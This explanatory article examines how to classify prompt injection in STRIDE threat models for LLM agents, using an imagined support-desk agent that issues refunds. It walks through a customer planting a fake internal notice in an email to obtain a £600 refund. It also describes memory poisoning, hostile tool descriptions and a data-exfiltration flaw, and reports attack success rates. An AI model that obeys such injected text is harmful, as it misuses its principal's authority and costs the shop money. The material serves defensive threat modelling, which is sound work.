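# Prompt injection as tampering in LLM agent threat models, and how to revise the model when a deterministic checkpoint replaces instruction-following defences

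## Threat models, agents and the example used throughout

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow instructions the attacker has no authority to give. If the model only answers questions in a chat window, the attacker gets an improper answer, but if other software turns the model's output into emails, database changes or payments, the attacker may get money. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, published the third version of its list for LLM applications in August 2026. Practitioners put prompt injection at the top for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*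 (2026). Recorded incidents are relatively few, so the ranking probably reflects what practitioners expect as much as what they have experienced.

Security engineers deal with a danger like this by writing a threat model, which lists what can go wrong in a system, what its builders do about it and what risk is left. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about security and privacy. The representation is usually a diagram. The analysis can be an informal conversation at a whiteboard, as long as somebody writes down the result.

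### Four questions

Much current threat modelling is based on four questions. Adam Shostack, a consultant who formerly worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, developed their wording between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he explains why he chose that wording and why he dislikes paraphrases.

A team sets its scope by asking "What are we working on?" Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to reopen the whole system, including parts it finished long ago and can now change only with great difficulty. A team that adds one safeguard to a running product is working on that safeguard and the parts of the product it affects.

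"What can go wrong?" is deliberately broad, so that people with no security training can answer it. Teams that want more structure use a checklist of threat types, and some also write each answer in a set sentence format. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends a one-sentence threat statement that names the attacker, what they need beforehand, what they do, the result and the assets affected.

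Shostack allows four kinds of answer to the question "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate a risk (make it less likely or less harmful), eliminate it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, for example by buying insurance. Elimination often means dropping a feature. His example is a company that collects pictures of identity documents at sign-up, never uses them again, and decides they are not worth the burden of securing.

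"Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether a diagram existed and whether the team had found threats, filed them as bugs and fixed the bugs. Shostack now uses it to ask whether the work was both effective and efficient. The Manifesto, which he co-wrote, uses the softer wording "a good enough job". Under the same question, AWS advises teams to treat the threat model as a living document and to define in advance what will trigger a review, such as a feature that significantly changes the data flows or that affects authentication, authorisation or logging. A new control that determines which of an agent's actions go ahead changes authorisation, so on this advice it calls for a revised threat model.

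### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Threat modellers usually answer the question about scope with a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 magazine article by four Microsoft engineers (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues), is the standard account and uses four basic elements. A process is a running program or computation. A data store is a file, a database or anything else that holds data at rest. A data flow is data moving between two elements, drawn as a one-way arrow. An external entity, which the article calls an "interactor", is a person, service or server outside the system that supplies data to it or takes data from it.

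The article also adds the trust boundary, a dotted line between parts of the system that are trusted to different degrees. Hernan and colleagues call this the most subjective element because trust depends on the purpose. People trust a dentist with their teeth but not with their spark plugs. In their worked example, a sales force sends accounting files from its laptops to a central server. The first version of the diagram shows the accounting software on each laptop in some detail, and the improved version replaces it with a plain external entity. An attacker who controls a laptop need not run the company's software or follow its protocol, so the server's designers may not assume anything about what happens on the laptop's side of the boundary.

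The article also gives some rules for catching a bad diagram. Every data store needs something that writes to it and something that reads from it, and data cannot move from a user to a disk without a process to carry it. Both rules matter for LLM systems, where it is easy to draw "the AI" as a single box and leave out the program that copies text into the model and acts on its output.

Shostack (2026) argues in *PHANTOM-B* that ordinary data-flow diagrams can represent language models and their tools without any new notation. The paper proposes a separate checklist for the LLM parts of a system, but holds that the older checklist, STRIDE, still applies to the system as a whole.

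### The six STRIDE categories

STRIDE is an acronym for six categories of threat, each of which is the failure of one property that a secure system should have. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* and a teaching chart that Shostack published while helping the company's product teams with their threat models. The receipt example comes from the documentation for Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool.

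| Category | Property it violates | Meaning | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | A server passes itself off as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without authorisation | An intruder alters a program library on disk, or a packet crossing the network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A buyer denies receiving a parcel and the vendor holds no signed receipt |
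| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people with no right to see it | Someone publishes a customer list on a website |
| Denial of service | Availability | Stopping or degrading a service for its users | An attacker crashes a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without proper authorisation | A remote internet user runs commands on a company's machine |

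Integrity here means that "data and system resources are only changed in appropriate ways by appropriate people", as Hernan and colleagues define it. This is broader than "nobody altered the file" because it covers system resources as well as stored data, and it takes into account how a change is made and who makes it.

A team applies the list to each element of the diagram in turn. In the 2006 scheme, all six categories apply to a process. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while external entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. The team records a threat for each combination of element and category that makes sense, decides what to do about it, and repeats the exercise until it can accept the remaining threats.

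The categories overlap, and one threat often leads to another. Somebody who poses as an administrator (spoofing) can then shut the server down (denial of service). In the sales-force example, an attacker might delete a salesperson's machine from the list of approved systems, so that this person can no longer register sales. Hernan and colleagues say this could be called denial of service, but they call it tampering and advise readers not to get too hung up on the terminology. Prompt injection is even harder to classify, and there are rival classifications of it.

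They also concede that examining a system part by part cannot prove the whole secure. Threats often appear only when somebody joins two systems, because the combination breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. Their example is a system that was designed for a private network and later connected to the internet. A support mailbox is another case. While only employees read it, they can ignore a strange demand in an email. Once somebody connects a language model and a payment system to the mailbox, an email can trigger a payment.

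### The agent loop

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions that software tools then carry out. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps in code. In an agent, the model's output determines which tool runs next and when the task is finished. The guide adds that agents are often simple to implement, with a model using tools in a loop.

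One turn of the loop has four steps.

1. Read. The agent program assembles a prompt, meaning all the text the model will process on this turn. It normally begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and continues with the task and any material gathered so far.
2. Decide. The model generates text. Some of that text may be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
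3. Call. Ordinary software parses the request and runs the tool, which might query a database or send a message.
4. Read the result. The program appends the tool's output to the prompt, and the next turn begins.

The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches its turn limit. "Decide" is shorthand here, because until the third step the model has only produced text, and a tool call has no effect unless software executes it.

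The fourth step gives an attacker an opening. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its classification of attacks on machine learning that an agent feeds the results of its actions back to the model as context, and that hostile input there could hijack the agent into performing the attacker's actions.

NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker controls. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user of the system and types the hostile text into it. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also counts accidents as direct injection, where a user's innocent input causes behaviour that nobody intended. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in content that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. The attacker needs no access to the agent, only the ability to write something it will later process. David C,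 a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025): a job applicant can hide text in a CV if the recruiter uses a model to score applications. Shostack gives a friendlier example, in which a comment in his company's website contains a request for any LLM that summarises the page to praise his training courses.

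Both forms are possible because the developer's instructions and the stranger's text reach the model as one run of text, and current models, as David C puts it, "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt".

### A support desk that can issue refunds

The example used throughout is an imaginary online shop that puts an LLM agent on its support desk. The design is not unusual. Anthropic names customer support as one of two especially promising uses for agents, and says such an agent can access customer data and order history and issue refunds.

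The shop's agent reads the emails that arrive at the support address. It has three tools: one looks up a customer's record, one sends a reply, and one issues a refund through the shop's payment provider. The system prompt describes the job and the shop's refund rules. In an ordinary case, a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model's first output is a request to look up the order. The record shows a £40 kettle delivered on Tuesday. The model's next output is a request to refund £40, and the refund tool reports success. Its last output is a short apology, which the reply tool sends without any employee having seen any of these steps.

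In the starting design, the refund tool uses the shop's own credentials with the payment provider, so it can refund any order, not just the sender's. It issues a refund for every request that contains a valid order number and an amount. The refund rules exist only as sentences in the system prompt.

The table lists the elements of the system with the flows between them, and the trust boundary that each flow crosses.

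| Data flow | From | To | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Sender (external entity) | Support mailbox (data store) | Edge of the shop's systems |
| Email text | Support mailbox | Model (process), through its prompt | **Context boundary** |
| Standing instructions | System prompt file (data store) | Model, through its prompt | None |
| Proposed tool call | Model | Lookup, reply or refund tool (processes) | **Action boundary** |
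| Customer record | Customer database (data store) | Lookup tool | None |
| Tool result | Lookup, reply or refund tool | Model, through its prompt | **Context boundary** |
| Refund order | Refund tool | Payment provider (external entity) | Edge of the shop's systems |
| Outgoing reply | Reply tool | Customer (external entity) | Edge of the shop's systems |

The context boundary is where outside text enters the model's prompt or memory. It lies further in than the edge of the shop's systems, so an email in the mailbox doesn't affect the agent until the agent program copies it into a prompt. Tool results cross the same boundary, which is easy to overlook because they come from the shop's own database. But a customer record contains text written by customers, such as delivery notes, and an attacker can leave instructions there weeks before the agent reads them.

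The action boundary is where the model's output, until then only text, becomes a tool call with real effects, such as the shop losing £40 or somebody receiving a letter in its name. Every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through this one flow.

In the form AWS recommends, the threat is roughly that a person who can send email to the support address can place instructions in a message that lead the model to request a refund the shop does not owe, which costs the shop money and leaves false entries in its payment records. The inherent risk is the risk before any control is counted, or, in NIST's glossary entry for *Inherent Risk*, the risk "in the absence of any direct or focused actions by management". The residual risk is what remains once the shop counts the controls it has in place, which agrees with NIST's entry for *residual risk*. Somebody at the shop has to accept the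 residual risk, however the shop scores it.

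## How injected text changes what an agent does

Suppose a customer bought a £600 coffee machine from the shop eight months ago. It works well, but he wants to keep it and get his money back. The system prompt allows refunds only within 30 days of delivery. He emails the support address with an ordinary question about descaling. In a paragraph below it, worded like an internal notice from the shop, he instructs the agent to refund his order in full.

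### The path of one email

The email arrives in the support mailbox. So far, the only change is that the mailbox holds one more message. The mail server could catch a forged sender address or a known spam pattern, but this sender is a real customer writing from his own account.

Next, the agent program fetches the message, still exactly as the customer wrote it, from the mailbox. The program therefore has a reliable record of the message's origin, but in the shop's design it does not use that record.

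The program then copies the text into the prompt, which is where the tampering begins. The email and the system prompt file are unchanged, but the model's input now contains a stranger's rule on refunds that contradicts the shop's, when it should contain only the shop's rules. The code that assembles the prompt, often called the prompt builder, is the component that could detect this. It can establish that the text came from outside, but it can't reliably distinguish a customer's request from an attacker's instruction, since both are English sentences about refunds.

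The added paragraph makes the model more likely to output a refund request, when it would otherwise most likely reply about descaling. The surrounding software receives only the output, so it cannot detect this change unless it runs the model again without the email and compares the results.

The model outputs a call to the refund tool with two arguments, the customer's order number and £600, both chosen by the attacker. The tool dispatcher, the code that parses the call and passes it to the tool, could detect the problem by looking up the delivery date. In the starting design, the software checks only for a valid order number and an amount, so the call goes through.

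Finally, the refund tool sends the refund request to the payment provider under the shop's credentials, and £600 goes back to the customer's card, changing the shop's bank balance and payment records. After the tool reports success, the model will probably write a polite email confirming the refund. The provider is unlikely to notice a problem, because the request is properly authenticated and looks just like the refund for the broken kettle. An employee who compares refunds with returned goods might find it at the end of the month.

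The log may give an earlier warning. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the log can reveal one that is still being prepared. At the shop, these might be a run of refund requests with malformed order numbers.

### One stream for data and instructions

Databases have a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If the site's code builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will execute it. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with gaps and supplies the visitor's text separately, as values to fill them. The database takes the command's structure only from the part the programmer wrote, so it cannot execute the visitor's text as a command.

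In an article published by the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns security professionals against assuming that prompt injection can be fixed the way SQL injection was. SQL already distinguishes instructions, which the engine executes, from data, which it stores or uses in a query, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it, and the shop's refund rule and the customer's paragraph are both tokens. David C thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can induce to misuse its privileges.

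The shop's lookup tool can put the order number into a parameterised query, so any SQL in that field will do no harm. The model has no equivalent protection, because even if the shop puts its rules in one slot and the email in another, it can't guarantee that the model will treat the email purely as data.

Special markers divide a chat model's prompt into roles, such as system, user and tool result, and developers train the model to give some roles more authority than others. But the markers enter the same sequence as everything else. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these markers matter inside the model. They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in the markers for every role in turn, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same for every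 role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

The researchers then relabelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool results and applied the classifier to them in four models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. The classifier still rated the messages 76–88% likely to be user text and at most 20% likely to be a tool result, because the style of the text outweighed its label.

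They also tested whether this affects what an agent does. An agent summarised web pages that contained a command to send a secret file to an outside server. The researchers framed the same command in 212 different ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most. This is good evidence that the apparent source of a command matters, but not every injected command works. In another of their agent tests, a plain imitation of a user's command succeeded in only 0–2% of attempts against all but one of the models, and in 26% against the exception. Success rose to 56–70% when the researchers added text that imitated the model's own reasoning.

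Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a stronger claim. They offer a proof that, in models which process instructions and data through the same internal representations, no mechanism inside the model can guarantee perfect prevention. Part of the argument concerns an observer who has to guess from a representation whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

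½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two distributions of representations differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The word "refund" starts out as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the system prompt or the email. The distributions therefore overlap, TV is below 1, and some error is unavoidable.

That step is sound for the initial representations, but it proves less than the title suggests. A model then combines each token with its surroundings, and the later representations determine its output. Pant and colleagues only assume that the distributions overlap in those later representations. Their result also rules out only a perfect guarantee, so it does not show how often a model will fail. They exclude designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems in which a mechanism outside the model authorises tool calls.

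Even if the model separated data from instructions perfectly, the shop would still have two problems, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises for agents in general. First, an agent often has to act on what it reads. When a customer writes "please send the replacement to my new address", the shop wants the agent to follow that instruction. Second, hostile data can influence the arguments of a tool call without containing any instruction. A customer who falsely reports a broken kettle can get a refund from an agent that follows the shop's rules exactly.

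### Two places where tampering occurs

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for these weaknesses in the source code around the model, including the parts that build prompts, write to memory and dispatch tool calls. They built CLAWAUDIT, a set of rules for automated code analysis, and tested it on OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer with access to files, the command line and messaging accounts.

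They began with a data-flow diagram and asked, at each trust boundary, what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and what component mediates between the two. They then applied STRIDE, leaving out repudiation, which concerns audit logs, and most denial of service, which shows up only when the program runs. They derived one category of weakness each from spoofing, information disclosure and elevation of privilege, and two from tampering.

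One type of vulnerability is in prompt handling, where untrusted text enters the prompt or the agent's memory. In one published OpenClaw vulnerability, the program copied the name of a working folder into the system prompt, so anyone who controlled that name could place instructions in the most trusted part of the prompt. The other type is in tool and skill execution, where data from the model or a user influences a file operation, a system command or the loading of a skill (an add-on for the agent). A typical example is a file path that leads outside the folder the tool should be confined to.

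Zhang and colleagues keep the two apart because they occur in different code and need different checks. A function that strips control characters from text before it enters the prompt does nothing about an argument that the model generates afterwards. For the support desk, the two points coincide with the context boundary and the action boundary, and the three questions have these answers:

| Question | Context boundary | Action boundary |
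|---|---|---|
| What attacker-controlled data crosses? | The body of the email, and any text written by customers in the records that the lookup tool returns | The order number and amount in the proposed refund |
| What privileged operation follows? | The model treats the text as a trusted instruction when it generates the next action | The refund tool orders a payment with the shop's credentials |
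| What component mediates? | The prompt builder | The tool dispatcher |

The action boundary fits the scheme less neatly than the context boundary. Most of the execution weaknesses in the audit involve an argument that escapes the intended operation, such as the stray file path. The £600 refund, however, is a well-formed request for a real order at the right price. It is wrong only because the shop's rules forbid it, and those rules are not in the code, so an auditor could read the refund tool and find no bug. Zhang and colleagues report that their own rules do not reliably detect this kind of flaw, where the code looks correct to anyone who does not know the intended policy.

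Their measurements support CLAWAUDIT as a search aid. They set aside 217 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities while writing the rules. Adding the rules raised the share of these that one analysis tool detected from 21.7% to 66.8%, and another tool's share from 13.8% to 75.1%. The results were much noisier on OpenClaw's current code, where only 6 of 50 sampled warnings were genuine matches. These measurements don't directly test the division of tampering. The case for dividing it is that the components differ. That difference should hold for any agent that builds prompts and dispatches tool calls, but the researchers have evaluated only OpenClaw.

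### Other entry points

If the shop lets its agent search help articles or the web, an attacker can also inject text through a retrieved document, which enters the prompt through the same code as an email and can have the same effect.

Tool descriptions are easier to miss because they look like part of the program. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The server that provides a tool also describes it in ordinary language, and the agent's client software adds this description to the model's context. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven clients and found that five did not validate the descriptions before doing so. If the shop adds a parcel-tracking tool from another company, hostile text in the tool's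 description can influence how the agent handles every email, including those unrelated to parcels.

Tool results can contain instructions, but they can also do damage as plain data. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks on MCP systems, includes parameter poisoning, in which an attacker secretly changes a value the agent uses, such as an account identifier. If an attacker alters the order number in a lookup result, the model may follow its instructions correctly and still request a refund on the wrong order.

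Stored memory makes the alteration last. The shop's agent starts each email afresh, but suppose the shop later lets it keep notes on customers. In March, a hostile email leads it to record that a certain customer is exempt from the 30-day limit. In June, the same customer sends a request with no injected text. The program retrieves the note, and the model requests the refund. *MemoryDojo* (2026) writes the material recalled in session *t* as ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the current request, M_{t−1} is the memory left by earlier sessions and ρ is the retrieval method. An attacker who has already altered M_{t−1} does not need to change x_t.

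*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways such a note can get written. The incoming text may contain a direct instruction to remember something, or the system prompt may contain an instruction to save anything relevant. The program may summarise a long session into memory when the prompt fills up, or the agent may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Typically, nothing checks the model's output before it is saved to memory. Attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, had an average success rate of 50.46%, and agents that wrote and retrieved memories more aggressively were easier to exploit.

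A stored note has to be retrieved before it can do harm. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories in up to 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model. The overall success rate is lower than either figure because some planted memories are never retrieved.

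Attacks of this kind have worked on a released product. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS that let a hostile website or document plant instructions in the app's memory feature. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the web address of an invisible image.

*Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that summarising or trimming the memory does not reliably remove such instructions, and recommends recording the provenance of each entry. At the shop, the program could attach a provenance label, set outside the model, to show that the note from March came from a customer's email. Without the label, the program could not tell the note in June from one that the shop's own staff had written.

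## Why injection is filed under tampering, and the rival classifications

The shop's team has to choose a STRIDE category before it can enter the £600 refund in its threat model, and published threat models differ on which one to use. Some classify injection by what the attacker does to the LLM's input, and others by what the attacker gains, usually the use of somebody else's authority.

### The case for tampering

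The argument for classifying injection as tampering is that the loss of integrity comes first. Once the customer's false refund rule is in the prompt, someone without authorisation has changed data that controls the system. Money might then move or a customer record might leak, but integrity is lost even if the model ignores the rule.

Injection also counts as tampering under the 2006 scheme for applying STRIDE, which allows only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service as threats to a data flow. The email reaches the model through a data flow, and an attacker's instruction in that flow is not itself a leak or an outage, so tampering is the only category left.

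Injection can also do harm when the model has almost no privilege to misuse. In David C's example of the CV with hidden text, the recruiter gets a false score even if the model can only produce scores. A threat model that treated injection purely as a misuse of privilege would have no obvious place for this harm.

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to LLM systems, rewrites the STRIDE definitions. Its definition of tampering covers an adversary who manipulates training data, configuration files or the model's inputs and outputs. Prompt injection manipulates the model's inputs, so it counts as tampering under this definition.

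### An attacker who alters no file

The customer might fairly reply that he tampered with nothing. He sent an email to an address meant for receiving email. He did not break into the shop's systems or alter anyone else's message, and the system prompt file is unchanged.

*AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence against injection, assumes an attacker in this position, who cannot modify the agent, its system instruction or its tools but can manipulate what the agent receives. In the paper's notation, the agent's next tool call is

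T = A(I_sys, I_u, C_t)

where A is the agent, I_sys the system instruction, I_u the user's request and C_t the outside material the agent has read. Indirect injection replaces C_t with C_t ⊕ δ, where δ is the attacker's text, and leaves the other two inputs alone. The attacker has changed no program, but he has changed one of the three inputs that determine the action. C_t ought to supply only information. If the model treats δ as though it belonged to I_sys, the shop's own instructions no longer settle what the agent does.

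SQL injection has the same structure. A visitor enters text in a form meant to accept it, and neither the website's code nor the database engine changes. Huang and colleagues nevertheless classify both SQL injection and operating-system command injection as tampering in their threat model of the Model Context Protocol.

Moia and colleagues address a similar worry in a footnote about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules. They concede that a jailbreak may leave the model's file unchanged, but count it as a loss of integrity because the model then behaves unpredictably and differently from how its developers programmed it. This test is too broad, because nearly every successful attack makes a system behave in ways its developers didn't intend, so tampering would absorb most of the other five categories. It is safer to base the classification on the data. The shop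 relies on the finished prompt its software builds, and that prompt now contains an instruction from someone with no right to give one.

Part of the objection holds, because whether a change is a loss of integrity depends on whether it was appropriate, and a customer is entitled to write some things in an email. A customer who falsely claims that his kettle arrived broken also changes the model's input and gets money by it, but making a claim is a proper use of the email. That is fraud, and it would be a stretch to call it tampering. The classification therefore works only if the shop has decided what an incoming email may contribute, for instance facts and requests but no refund rules. Stored memory doesn't raise this difficulty, because the false note that the agent saved in March is an unauthorised change to stored data, which is tampering in the ordinary sense.

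### Five threat models compared

Huang and colleagues applied STRIDE to five components of a Model Context Protocol system and listed 57 threats. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) gives each STRIDE category a new meaning for AI systems. The security company Sophos applied the original categories in an undated article. The article is probably from 2023, because it describes OWASP's first list for LLM applications as a draft in progress. *Threat Model* (Lavkush Kumar, 2026) covers AegisAgent, a product that checks an agent's actions before they run.

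| Source | Category given to injection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Tampering | Malicious prompts manipulate the model's behaviour or leak data |
| Moia and colleagues | Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, plus elevation of privilege where the injection leads to code execution | Tampering includes manipulation of model inputs and outputs; no separate reason for the other categories |
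| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Elevation of privilege, under the new name "alignment bypass" | Getting past a model's safety guardrails counts as privilege escalation; tampering means poisoned data or models |
| Sophos | Spoofing and tampering in its table, spoofing and information disclosure in its text | A manipulated prompt can produce inappropriate responses or leak sensitive information |
| Kumar | Elevation of privilege | Untrusted content drives a privileged action; tampering means altered approvals, receipts or monitoring data |

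The entry in the Model Context Protocol study is weaker support for tampering than it looks, because Huang and colleagues give the label a one-line description and do not argue for it. They also apply the category broadly, to 22 of their 57 threats, including remote code execution and over-reliance on a model's output. Their classification of "excessive agency", where a model with too much autonomy makes unauthorised decisions, is more informative. It has its own row under elevation of privilege, so the study records the manipulation of the model separately from the misuse of its authority.

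The same study scores each threat with DREAD, a Microsoft method that adds up ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, scores 46.5 out of 50. None of the five ratings depends on the STRIDE category, so relabelling the threat would not change its score.

Moia and colleagues allow several categories per threat, which makes their tables useful for comparing cases. They assign tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to an application that retrieves hostile text from a web page, with a severity of 5.9 on CVSS, a standard ten-point scale. For an agent that receives a malicious email and executes the instruction hidden in it, they assign the same three categories plus elevation of privilege, and a severity of 7.1. They list the email case under remote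 code execution, and they also add elevation of privilege to a code-execution threat in the web application. Tampering appears in every case, and the addition of elevation of privilege seems to depend on what the software does with the model's output.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify only poisoning as tampering because, in their account, a loss of integrity causes permanent changes in behaviour. A paragraph in one email affects one run of the agent, so it does not meet their definition. The March note is hard to classify this way because nobody has retrained the model, but the agent will keep retrieving the note for months.

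Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's case study is also evidence against classifying injection as a privilege problem, because they treated it there as an integrity problem. They tested a chatbot that read customer emails, using 50 hostile prompts three times each, and identified "alignment bypass" through indirect injection as a likely threat. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put delimiters around each email, which changed what entered the prompt but did not limit what the chatbot was permitted to do. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%, though these figures are approximate because several of the published percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of trials.

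The Sophos article deserves less weight because it is old and its table and text disagree. Classifying injection as spoofing has some basis, but the impersonation takes place inside the prompt and is better described as a technique that makes the tampering work. Ye and colleagues found that injected commands succeeded far more often when the model's internal activations registered them as a user's text, and the coffee-machine owner worded his paragraph like an internal notice. But the owner wrote from his own account, so he would have passed a check on the sender's identity.

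Kumar's choice follows from AegisAgent's position between an agent and its tools. The product's own data consists of approvals, receipts for completed actions and monitoring events, so tampering in this threat model means tampering with those. Typically, an attacker gets a harmless action approved and then runs a different one. The row for injection is headed "Indirect prompt injection → privileged action", which combines the cause and the consequence, so it fits naturally under elevation of privilege.

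### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a component that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority induced it to. The term goes back to a 1988 article by N. Hardy. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, applies it to agents with tools, where a manipulated prompt causes wrong actions as well as wrong text. David C's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" draws on the same idea.

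At the shop, the customer cannot order a payment from the payment provider, but his email leads the agent to order one. In effect he has gained a capability without authorisation, which is elevation of privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) develops this reading. Text that entered the system as data takes on the authority of an instruction, so the attacker starts an action that is carried out with the legitimate user's authority. The paper concludes that severity grows with the agent's authority, which is right, since the same email would cost the shop nothing if the agent had no refund tool. Its other conclusion, that the vulnerability lies in the authority structure and not in the input, goes too far, because the recruiter's model gives a false score even though it has no authority to act.

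The agent's permissions don't change, so "elevation" is an awkward word. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, avoids the problem by listing two threats. In its version of the confused deputy, the agent is authorised to act, but nobody intended this use of its authority. In privilege escalation through injection, the text causes the agent to acquire or exercise permissions beyond what its task requires, for example by requesting broader access. The £600 refund belongs under confused deputy because issuing refunds is part of the support agent's job. If the email led the agent to request access to the staff payroll, that would be escalation.

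*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a narrower definition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused-deputy attack occurs when

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R but (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

where s_user is the authenticated user who started the task, s_agent is the agent and s_target is the resource it accesses. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, supplies it. The agent should have acted with the employee's permissions and not its own.

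Taken literally, this condition holds for every refund at the shop, including the one for the broken kettle, because no customer has direct access to the payment provider. The shop can make the condition useful by defining the resource more narrowly, as a refund on a particular order in particular circumstances. The customer with the kettle then has permission for that refund, while the coffee-machine owner does not have permission for theirs.

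Restricting an agent to its user's permissions does not help when the user has every permission the attack needs. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains instructions to send the employee's files elsewhere. The employee may read and send those files, so the formal condition is not met, and the restricted assistant could still send them. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes this from the classical confused deputy problem, in which the uncertainty is about which party the deputy is serving. In prompt injection, the uncertainty is about what that party intended, because the agent cannot reliably distinguish a request to fetch a page from instructions on the page. "Elevation of privilege" therefore poorly describes how the attack works in a case like this, even though the harm comes through the agent's privileges.

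### Critics of STRIDE for agents

Other writers doubt that STRIDE is the right checklist for the job, whichever category a team chooses.

Shostack's PHANTOM-B lists prompt injection as a threat in its own right. The name is an acronym for eight threats: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He intends them as prompts for discussion "rather than categories", and warns that a team may have trouble fitting a real threat under a heading. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, he contrasts this approach with lists of common vulnerabilities, which cannot show a team how its own system will fail. He says that a team can apply the method to any LLM deployment in under an hour, but gives no measurements.

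He thinks a successful injection shows that controls have failed. In his example, an employee's expense claim includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve staff expenses that broke the rules than to argue. If a model processes the claim with no other controls, the company pays for a stay at the Ritz.

At the shop, a PHANTOM-B session would probably produce three entries where STRIDE produces one. Under prompt injection, the team would write that a customer's email can trigger a refund outside the 30-day limit. Under over-reliance, it would write that no employee sees a refund before it goes out. Under missing security engineering, it would write that the refund rules exist only as sentences in the system prompt. These entries are more specific than "tampering" and closer to what the team has to fix. However, PHANTOM-B deliberately contains no defences, and the team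 would still need a STRIDE category for the email when it analysed the mailbox and the payment provider.

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Ken Huang, 2025), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, goes further and calls STRIDE a starting point that needs "significant augmentation". Huang argues that STRIDE lacks the scope for attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, and deals poorly with autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents. His poisoning example is not very persuasive, since the Model Context Protocol study and STRIDE-AI both place poisoning under tampering without difficulty. He has a stronger case on interactions, because a threat can arise from an exchange in which each agent works as designed.

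His alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance, which cuts across all the others
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents deal with users and business applications

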